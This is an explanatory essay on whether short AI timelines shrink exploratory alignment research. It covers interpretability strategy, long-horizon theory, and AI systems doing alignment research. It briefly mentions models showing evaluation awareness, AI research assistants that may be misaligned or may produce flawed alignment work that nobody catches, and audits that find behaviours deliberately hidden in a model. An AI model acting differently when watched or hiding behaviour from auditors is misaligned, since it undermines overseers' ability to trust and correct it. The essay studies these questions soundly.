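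Each d is a direction that ideally represents one concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. Most f values are zero. The approximation error is whatever the sum leaves out.

The team found ways to reduce this error without using more concepts at a time. But nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what they could learn about a model by reducing it. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's decision, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

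The team learned more by trying the method on specific tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few dictionary entries would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but this mostly proved false. The method also did poorly at making models unlearn information. It was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or place. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods worked better.

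Other obstacles affected reverse-engineering more generally. When researchers disable one part of a network, for instance, other parts can compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Models were also starting to work as agents and to reason at length before answering, so researchers had more to explain.

These problems would have been just as serious if AGI were a century away. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda had already said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, and he described technical and practical barriers. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement had made a similar shift almost a year earlier because ambitious work did not seem to be succeeding. In a bandit problem, poor results lower the value of an option however long the horizon is.

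### What short timelines added

Google DeepMind did give timelines as a reason, but only one among several:

| Reason for the change | Does it depend on short timelines? |
|---|---|
| Full reverse-engineering still looks far off | No |
| Existing techniques struggle with large models, agents and long reasoning | No |
| Newer models behave in ways that matter for safety and that researchers can study now | No, although the same progress may shorten timelines |
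| Research with frequent feedback moves faster | No |
| Work that pays off within two to five years is especially valuable | Yes |

The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years. It thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to deserve extra weight, because researchers can most usefully influence what happens in those scenarios. It also said that it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, and that readers confident in very long timelines would not share all of its urgency.

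Timelines therefore seem to have added to the team's other reasons for its decision. The team's own account isn't enough to establish how much they contributed, because people sometimes misjudge why they changed their minds. An employer's need for useful results could produce the same change. The team denied that it was trying to prove its worth to Google and said it had a lot of autonomy, but outsiders can't easily check this.

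### Two weeks to explore

The new approach still lets researchers begin an exploratory project without a proxy task, as long as they start somewhere likely to be informative, such as a recent model's unexpected behaviour. They set a time limit, usually two weeks, and stop every few days to ask what they have found. At the end they look for a task that would show whether the insight is real. If they can't find one, they can extend the project once, again with a time limit, or move on.

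By the rule in the worked example, a two-week test is worthwhile for anyone with more than seven weeks left, so even the shortest timelines leave room for such tests. But two weeks may be too short to recognise a good idea. If a promising line of work produces its first encouraging result at a random time, after six months on average, a two-week test would detect that result only about 7% of the time, and a four-week test about 14%.

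Google DeepMind's team acknowledged that one project might have gone nowhere under the team's own rules if it had begun with proxy tasks. A researcher working with Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wanted to know what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot normally presents, corresponds to inside the model. The project had no clear goal for a month or two, until the researcher found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. That finding led to the first testable questions, such as whether strengthening the direction makes a model harder to manipulate. DeepMind's team thought Lindsey's team could work under looser limits because that team had unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

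DeepMind's team also suggested flexible time limits, with longer ones for slow work such as developing new kinds of network. It said that a researcher could try a different approach to the same hard problem every two weeks. A failed check ends the project but not the researcher's job, which makes it less discouraging than the halfway review in Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment, where low profits ended the game.

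Some of the new work is still exploration. Applying a familiar technique to the next model is exploitation, but the team also looks for new behaviour that few people have studied, without knowing what it will find. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, had become an established research programme with standard measures of progress. The change was partly from one long project with an uncertain payoff to a series of shorter ones, also uncertain.

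### The argument over breakthroughs

In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected impact. He argued that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are almost impossible to predict. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

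Ngo also complained that much of AI safety no longer tried to solve alignment, though he later clarified that he was not mainly criticizing pragmatic interpretability. He thought some people were producing evidence to persuade politicians, while others were using engineering to make models somewhat safer. He wanted more science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that many people simply believe incremental work can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world happens this way. Another respondent, apparently Nanda, agreed, did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, and thought that searching for a new paradigm might reduce the risk even further or waste a great deal of time.

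The two sides disagreed mainly about whether partial fixes work, and neither side's argument depended on when AGI will arrive. Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, so he did not think everyone would die without a deep theory. But he thought engineering helps only with luck and can easily do harm, and that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were almost the only parts of the field that seemed robustly good. Shah accepted that any one project could backfire but expected the work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

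Elsewhere in the discussion, one commenter addressed timelines more directly, describing a mood in which people felt there was too little time for "the actual work" and did what they could instead. The commenter concluded that researchers should consider campaigning for more time. This is some evidence that short timelines were affecting how people thought about their work, but it is one person's impression.

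Interpretability researcher David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answered DeepMind's team with a story about Venetian glass. Around 1600, glassmakers on Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, a practical product that let people with poor sight keep working. Galileo used Murano glass to build a better telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because it could spot distant ships. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

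A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he hoped to clarify the great scientific disputes of his day. Bau agreed and revised the essay. Galileo's story is a good argument against demanding a practical use in advance, but a weaker one against time limits, because one clear night with a telescope is enough to see that Jupiter has companions. Like the story of Capecchi's gene targeting, stories about Galileo, Newton and Darwin also leave out the curious people who found nothing.

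DeepMind's team agreed that some of the field should follow curiosity without the team's restrictions, although its members disagreed about how much. It argued that researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. If so, moving a few people to practical problems would help, even if the ideal field still included some pure exploration. Whether such a move helps depends on how many people do each kind of work now, as in Kitcher's model of dividing chemists between two methods.

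### Ambitious work that continued

Other researchers kept pursuing the goal that DeepMind's team had left. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also published in December 2025, argued that a safety method is more likely to keep working on very different models if researchers deeply understand why it works. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, also thought ambitious work could have good feedback, because researchers can check their explanation of a behaviour by disabling everything in the network that the explanation leaves out.

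In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, which move information between words, and each head had 64 channels. Gao's group could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so by training new models that were easier to read, and the method cannot itself scale to the most advanced systems. A commenter thought ambitious work could still succeed in time because AGI might be more than a few years away and AI systems might do much of the research.

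People can also treat a lack of time as a reason to do more interpretability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, titled an essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* and called working out what models are thinking a task of overriding importance. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argued that both camps had identified something important and missed something else. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* was more critical and urged researchers to commit either to understanding a model or to improving a measured result, since a useful tool may explain very little.

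Late in 2026, several studies questioned whether researchers had needed sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. He estimated that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata had helped produce the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but he now thinks that he and others misread it.

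On this account, much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that expand during training to detect related patterns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two percentages come from different models and tools, and Cammarata cautions that the newer figure depends on what counts as one job. He presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

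In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea on a related model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, which is easier than distinguishing them from other passages on similar subjects.

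All of those sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons at each step and the largest needed 21.5%. But because the largest has far more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many in total. Larger models may therefore be sparser without being easier to understand.

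Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They describe a neuron that fires for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases the researchers sampled.

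Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. DeepMind's team would recognise these as proxy tasks, and had said it would welcome any ambitious method that demonstrably worked on them.

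It is too early to say that the ambitious programme has recovered. Describing most neurons does not explain how billions of connections combine to produce a decision. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs, and recalls that the field originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appeared. Still, researchers were making this progress a year after a leading team had moved on, so short timelines had not ended exploratory work in the field.

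### Whether timelines caused a shift

One team's decision is weak evidence of how a whole field divides its effort, and there are few staffing figures. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability that year. According to Wiblin, mechanistic interpretability as a whole had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. These figures suggest that pragmatic work was still in the minority, which matches the DeepMind team's impression.

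Neither figure shows how the balance between the two approaches has changed, and neither measures funding. The estimate of 30 to 60 covers a single year, and the growth to hundreds includes both pragmatic and ambitious work. The review's categories are also loose. It names Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers under pragmatic interpretability, but lists an essay by Amodei and a paper by Chalmers under *Other interpretability*. Counting papers would overrepresent short projects, since a two-week project can produce a paper much sooner than a long attempt at reverse-engineering.

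The evidence therefore does not show that shorter timelines caused alignment researchers to explore less. Even if exploration had reliably been shown to fall, the cause would be hard to identify, because progress in AI affects both timelines and the work available. For example, evaluation awareness was mostly a theoretical worry before 2025. Once models clearly displayed it, researchers had a good reason to study it in existing systems, and the same models were also a reason to expect AGI sooner.

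A better test would compare colleagues whose timelines differ. Researchers could report their timelines and how they divided their time each year, which would show whether those whose timelines shortened gave up more exploratory work than others on the same team. But people who already prefer practical work might be readier to believe in short timelines, so a randomised survey like Myers and Tham's would also help. It could ask alignment researchers to plan their next project assuming that AGI will arrive in three, ten or thirty years, with the date assigned at random.

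## The argument over long-horizon alignment research

A survey of that kind would show whether shorter timelines change researchers' plans. People who agree that time is short still disagree about whether it should change plans for long-horizon research, which is work that nobody expects to be usable for many years at the pace of human researchers. Agent foundations is the usual example.

### The case for work with early uses

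The argument against long-horizon research has three premises:

1. Alignment research reduces risk only if someone can use it before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.
2. On short timelines, long-horizon research will not be ready by then.
3. The same researchers could do something else that would be ready.

In a comment on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Charbel-Raphaël stressed the third premise, arguing that time spent on deep theory can't be spent on policy or on making existing systems safer. Others seem to share this view. *AI for agent foundations etc*, which asks how far current AI can help with theory, describes a general sense that such work can't be fast enough for many short timelines.

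The argument fails if the near-term alternatives are useless. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* points out that someone who is sure that nothing available soon can reduce the risk should take on long projects, however little time is left. They give up nothing by doing so, like the researcher in the worked example whose known method yields nothing. But that certainty is hard to justify, and the post's author does not share it. A commenter objected that people have done almost no work on near-term approaches, so nobody has shown that they fail.

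### Handing unfinished theory to AI

Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* in April 2025, accepts that human researchers may run out of time. His objection is that they may not have to finish the work themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will at some point do much of the research on alignment.
2. People can direct those systems towards a line of research only if someone has already made it clear enough to describe.
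3. Partial progress makes a line of research clearer, even if it is decades from practical use.

Unfinished theory therefore keeps some value on short timelines. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory (the theory of rational choice), because interpretability may be useful soon anyway. His argument applies even if AI is very unlikely to arrive late.

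Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. If the theory is wrong, handing it over could entrench bad ideas. People who have spent years on theory also have a motive to believe that it will still matter.

Theory that would be twenty times as valuable as the alternative with unlimited time is still twice as valuable after a tenfold cut, but few projects start with so large an advantage. Ord was less pessimistic about long-horizon work in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, guessing that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He based this on his own broad forecast and on the observation that people's best options are often several times better than their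 second-best.

Another commenter doubted that the approaches that suit human researchers would also suit AI. If they don't, people should focus on finding ways to check an approach, and on learning whether it can work, before handing it to AI. A theorist who followed this advice would start with the part most likely to make the theory fail, which is also sensible for anyone who expects to be interrupted.

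### Who would direct the AI researchers

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that somebody has to decide to run the research. If the AI workforce belongs to a few companies, their leaders will choose its projects, or will leave the choice to AI systems they trust. A theory those leaders don't respect is unlikely to get any attention, so the human work on it will probably be wasted. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should make their ideas credible, get wide agreement on how those ideas would help, and put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy.

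John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought this picture was entirely wrong. He argued that no company had kept a large lead for long, and that anyone could already use nearly the best models for their own research. As long as one leading company kept selling access, outsiders wouldn't need permission. On this view, researchers should learn to get good work out of AI instead of lobbying executives.

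Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would still control most of the computing power, and might use more of it for their own research once AI could speed that research up. Outsiders would then progress too slowly to matter. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would run short of computing power. Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling their best models, for example because the models had become too useful for cyberattacks. Ruthenis also noted that a 90-day lead matters little when progress is slow, but could mean a large gap in ability if AI accelerates AI research.

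Wentworth's answer is therefore strongest while AI is improving gradually. Jurkovic's condition matters more as the world approaches the rapid progress that makes people worry about short timelines. The condition also affects theorists more than people who study existing models, since companies have commercial reasons to want their models to behave well.

### Whether to trust the AI

Nesov's argument also assumes that the AI will do the work honestly and well. One reply to his post called this a big "if". Another said flatly that the AI that people want to use for research is misaligned. If so, handing it an unfinished theory of alignment means relying on a misaligned system to complete the theory.

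Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems could, without trying to deceive anyone, produce convincing alignment research with serious errors that nobody catches. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where even experts may disagree about whether an answer is right. They class choosing which research directions to pursue as a fuzzy task, and one that people are bad at supervising.

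That claim both supports and weakens Nesov's argument. If people can't easily tell whether an AI system has chosen a good direction, a direction that humans have already thought through is worth more. But people may be no better at telling whether the system has continued it correctly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or formal methods. He wants to use the results to help automate conceptual research safely. Much long-horizon theory is still conceptual, so a theorist might do the most good by turning a vague idea into a precise mathematical question, because people could then check the AI's answer.

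According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, hopes for a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. He thinks building such a model is much easier than aligning systems smarter than people. Anyone who shares his hope has a reason to do near-term research on making that first model trustworthy, even if they accept everything Nesov says, because all the theory left for the model to work out depends on its trustworthiness.

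### Work that has to happen in order

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long worked on agent foundations, argues that adding people cannot speed up some alignment research. In his simplified example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years. Four people could work on these in parallel, but adding more would not finish any of them sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, a two-year delay to these pieces would be fatal because they would not be finished in time, even if the other 900 person-years were complete.

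Soares thinks theory is mostly serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before, while observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among researchers. His evidence is historical. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of solitary thought, and he thinks fields often need a new generation to replace bad concepts. He used this argument to criticise people who speed up AI to learn more about alignment, but he did not want everyone to move into agent foundations, which he expected to fail.

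A 25-year piece of work will not be finished on a five-year timeline, however early it starts, so Soares's claim supports starting theory only if timelines turn out to be long or AI can take over the work. Whether AI would help depends on what kind of work fills the 25 years. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models a company where AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Extra systems would not shorten a serial task, but at that speed 25 years of pure thought would take ten months.

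Faster thinking by AI would also reduce the value of a human head start, since three years of human progress would save the AI only about five weeks. Those five weeks might still matter if people could use AI researchers safely for only a few months. Otherwise, the earlier work would mainly help by pointing the AI in a good direction, as Nesov argued.

Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that parts of an AI experiment have to wait for earlier computations. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each one requires technical advances such as faster chips. Copies of one model may also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. If theoretical progress needs new generations of researchers because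 older ones can't think beyond their own concepts, fast copies may not be enough.

A commenter on Nesov's post gave an example from ageing research, where scientists have to follow people for decades. AI could analyse those data quickly but could not go back and collect them, so humans have a strong reason to start collecting them now. Agent foundations has few slow measurements of this kind, which makes it easier for AI to catch up later.

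### The timelines in which effort counts most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most to reduce risks that threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential. Work done long before a danger arrives may address the wrong problem, or do what later researchers would have done more easily with better tools. For these reasons, Ord thought that specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. He saw stronger reasons to start early on training, recruiting people and deciding which problems matter.

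Ord also recognised that some research has to start early because its steps must happen in order, but he was least sure about this factor. The business examples he knew suggested a lead of a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25 years. When he wrote, a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. If the danger is much closer now, the same reasoning favours more direct research and less recruiting than it did then.

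Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about the date adds a reason to prepare for early arrival. If AI comes late, many other people will have worked on the problem by then, so one more person adds less. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, which means that ten times the resources make each extra unit a tenth as useful. The value of work aimed at AI arriving soon (S), compared with work aimed at AI arriving later (L), is then

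v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total resources the problem will eventually receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which made work on early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as work on late arrival. But guesses for the last ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and the lowest would reverse the result. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, preparing for late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt recommended taking both cases seriously. He defined "soon" as within 20 years, which meant by 2035.

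Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill of Forethought compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. They argued that the benefit of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by how good the future would be without one. They estimated that a future without a takeover would be 29% better (Taylor) or 54% better (MacAskill) if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition could leave a handful of people in control. By MacAskill's estimate, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk in that case by more than about 1.5 points.

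Taylor and MacAskill thought that experienced researchers who can start immediately might well meet that condition, because few others would have time to act. Funders probably would not, since it takes years to build organisations that can spend large sums well. For other work to improve the future, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favoured longer timelines. They called many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and said the ranking could have been different if they had made the estimates on another day.

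Their conclusion is only about which future to prepare for, so someone could agree that 2027 matters most and still prepare by developing theory for AI systems to continue. But Taylor and MacAskill expected little time in that case between AI that can do research under human control and AI far beyond human ability. They thought people were more likely to have an extended period to use such research systems in the later cases. Nesov's argument is therefore weakest for the very short timelines it was meant to address.

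### Choosing without a known date

The earlier bandit model with a random end date shows how much uncertainty about the deadline can change the choice between exploration and exploitation. *Timelines to what?*, which draws on the views of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. A constant risk starting in June 2026, with an average wait of seven years, fits both figures well. Someone who used only the 50% date would plan for a fixed deadline 4.75 years away.

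The table gives the longest test worth starting if, as in the worked example, a new line of research has a one-in-five chance of tripling a researcher's output after the test.

| | Fixed date in 4.75 years | Uncertain date, 7 years away on average |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher working alone | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| One of ten who could all use the result | 3.8 years | 11.3 years |

The last figure is so large because a group of ten still needs only a one-in-five chance of finishing in time. If the risk rose steeply each year, the longest worthwhile test would be shorter.

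Weighting each possible date by how much effort would matter in that case has the opposite effect, favoring shorter projects. If work counts for half as much with every five years that AI is delayed, because more people will be helping by then, this is equivalent to cutting the average wait from seven years to about 3.6. The longest worthwhile test falls to 1.2 years for the lone researcher and 5.7 years for the member of a group. Two people with identical forecasts can therefore disagree about whether a two-year project is worthwhile because one gives more weight to the early dates.

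*Timelines to what?* makes a similar calculation for a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes someone 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Greenblatt puts about 15% of the important decisions about AI before 2029 and 45% between then and the end of 2036. The student misses the 15% and gains 40% of the 45%, or 18%, so the degree is narrowly worthwhile. The advantage disappears if work before 2029 counts 1.2 times as much, and the degree is clearly not worthwhile if that work counts three times as much. Research aimed at late arrival does worse than a degree under this weighting, because researchers also have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

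Nesov's argument changes a different assumption in the model, that an unfinished test is worthless. If a lone theorist's project needs 20 years and the time available averages seven, the chance of finishing is about 6%. To justify the project, an unfinished theory would have to be worth about 6.8 years of the usable work the theorist could have done instead. If a thousand AIs later each did the equivalent of one human year of research on the subject, and the theory made them 1% more productive, the gain would be ten years of work, enough to justify the project. If nobody ran that research, or the theory misled the AIs, the theorist would have given up nearly seven years of useful work for almost nothing.

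In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord argues that the field should respond to the uncertainty with a balanced mix of work. He accepts that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready, but he rejects the advice that everyone should do it. The group figures in the table give some support to his view.

### Evidence that could settle parts of the dispute

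Nesov and Charbel-Raphaël disagree mainly about how much an unfinished theory would improve research done by AI, and researchers could start to measure this now. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving AI agents notes and code from completed research projects that were not in their training data, then comparing how well agents and people continue the work. If some agents received all the early notes and others only a few, comparing their results would show how much partial progress helps. Giving some agents notes from a mistaken approach would test whether a bad theory misleads them or they soon abandon it.

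Trammell says the limits on parallel research have barely been studied, and suggests another experiment, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. This would show when additional agents start to repeat one another's work. Researchers could also vary the agents' speed, and compare mathematical problems with experimental ones, to find out which kinds of research have to be done one step at a time. Success on a well-defined problem would still be weak evidence about Soares's hardest cases, where the difficulty is finding the right concepts.

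The choice of project also depends on the value of the alternative. Shah, who has more faith than Ngo in incremental safety work, would give up more by switching to theory, so the two could agree on every date in this section and still choose different projects.

Experiments on agents cannot show how long people will have between the first capable AI researchers and systems too powerful to control, or who will have access to those researchers. Both depend partly on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make. If they agreed to spend a year using AI researchers to work on alignment before building anything stronger, and let outsiders take part, unfinished alignment theory would be worth considerably more than if they raced each other.

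## Research done by AI systems

Leaving unfinished theory for AI systems to complete makes sense only if they are good at that kind of research. AI that can test uncertain ideas quickly would make more of them worth trying before a deadline. But if AI mainly speeds up work that is already easy to measure, researchers may produce far more while exploring less. Studies of other sciences have found signs of both effects.

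### Narrower topics and less familiar proteins

Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists using AI published about three times as many papers but that AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, measured that range on a kind of map. A language model placed each paper at a point, p, in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar subjects close together. The range of a batch of n papers is the distance from its centre, c, to the paper furthest away:

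range = max ‖pᵢ − c‖, where c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A single odd paper can determine this distance, but AI-assisted papers were also spread less evenly across the map. Scientists seemed to use AI mainly where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders had almost no influence on where they used it.

These figures compare AI-assisted papers with other papers, so they do not show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and most of the data come from the decades before chatbots. The concern is that science could narrow as more scientists adopt the same tools. In a radio report on WKMS (2026), James Evans, a co-author of the study, said that one person can rely on AI to analyse existing data and suggest directions without harm, but that it becomes "a public goods problem" if everyone does. Similarly,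 in the worked example, ten researchers would all gain from a test that none of them had a reason to run.

AlphaFold had a different effect. In July 2021 it gave biologists predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins at once, whereas laboratories had solved about 130,000 since the 1970s. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) used a database of about 570,000 well-documented proteins, 8% of which already had a structure from experiments. A prediction added little for those proteins but was new information for most of the others. Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups grew between 2017 and 2024.

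Before AlphaFold's release, research on solved and unsolved proteins had followed similar trends. Afterwards, research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, and the gain reached 35% to 40% by 2024. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite one of the main AlphaFold papers, which makes it less likely that something else caused the rise. But the average solved protein had previously attracted at least nine times as many papers as the average unsolved one, so even after a 40% relative rise the ratio would still be more than six to one. Early drug research showed no clear shift towards the unsolved proteins, perhaps because biologists first have to learn what these proteins do, though the data were noisy.

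Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached a similar conclusion from 245,396 experimental structures. Biologists had been studying fewer and fewer novel proteins for years, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold's release. The change occurred mainly in studies that cited AlphaFold and for proteins whose structures it predicted with high confidence.

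The two sets of findings are compatible because AI can help scientists in different ways. Training a model to find patterns requires data, which are most plentiful on subjects many people have already studied. AlphaFold learned from proteins with known structures, but it supplied information about proteins whose structures were unknown, where biologists had the least. Sun and colleagues suggest that AI's effect on a field depends on where it adds the most information.

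The studies also counted different things. Hao and colleagues identified AI-assisted papers from their titles and abstracts, so they probably would not have counted a biologist who looked up a predicted structure and then ran ordinary experiments as an AI user. Even in 2024, only about 2% of protein papers cited one of the main AlphaFold papers. AI can therefore broaden a field largely through papers that do not look like AI research.

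### More ideas than tests

Language models are more general than AlphaFold, and scientists use them to choose questions as well as to answer them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, they often asked it to suggest what to investigate. If thousands of people ask the same few models the same question, their projects could become more alike, although the study did not test this. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's analysis found that scientists used AI most where it already performed well, rather than on the problems they considered hardest.

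Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The journalist Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years, such as physical experiments or data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output.

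A longer list of ideas does not by itself increase exploration. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year benefits from a hundred extra hypotheses only if its scientists can pick out better ones to test. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), which includes an interview with Codreanu, reports that about half of the scientists surveyed said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Most said it was broadening research agendas and raising ambitions. Both could be true if AI introduces people to distant ideas but does more to speed up familiar work. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and it did not assess the quality of untested hypotheses.

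AI has sped up mathematics more than laboratory science, probably in large part because mathematicians and computers can check a proof against formal rules, while checking a prediction of what a protein does requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. Hall describes how, by September 2026, AI had solved open problems in mathematics, and some of the proofs had prompted accusations that AI companies were scooping academics. Drug discovery and experimental biology had not accelerated nearly as much.

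Nobody knew in advance which approach to these problems would succeed, so AI can do one important kind of exploratory work. But mathematicians had already stated the problems and agreed that they mattered. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions are worth studying. Finding definitions that are is often the hard part of a new theory.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

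Some alignment problems also have results that a computer can score. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results with little human direction.

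The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak model labelled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the agents looked for ways to train the strong model on those labels without teaching it the mistakes. Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after learning from correct labels. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

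Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each agent had its own workspace, but they shared code and posted their findings on a forum. The comparison is uneven because two people working eight hours a day would have put in only 112 hours, and they were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the agents succeeded in several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

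The agents needed help to explore widely. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine, with no assigned directions, soon settled on a few similar ideas, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This team made much less progress but still reached almost three times the human score.

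The agents did worse with more detailed guidance, both when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and when they started from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Wen and colleagues compared only one team that had assigned directions with one that didn't, so chance may explain part of the difference. But the result fits Zollman's simulations, in which communities that share everything can agree too early. It also suggests that a funder of automated research could preserve variety very cheaply.

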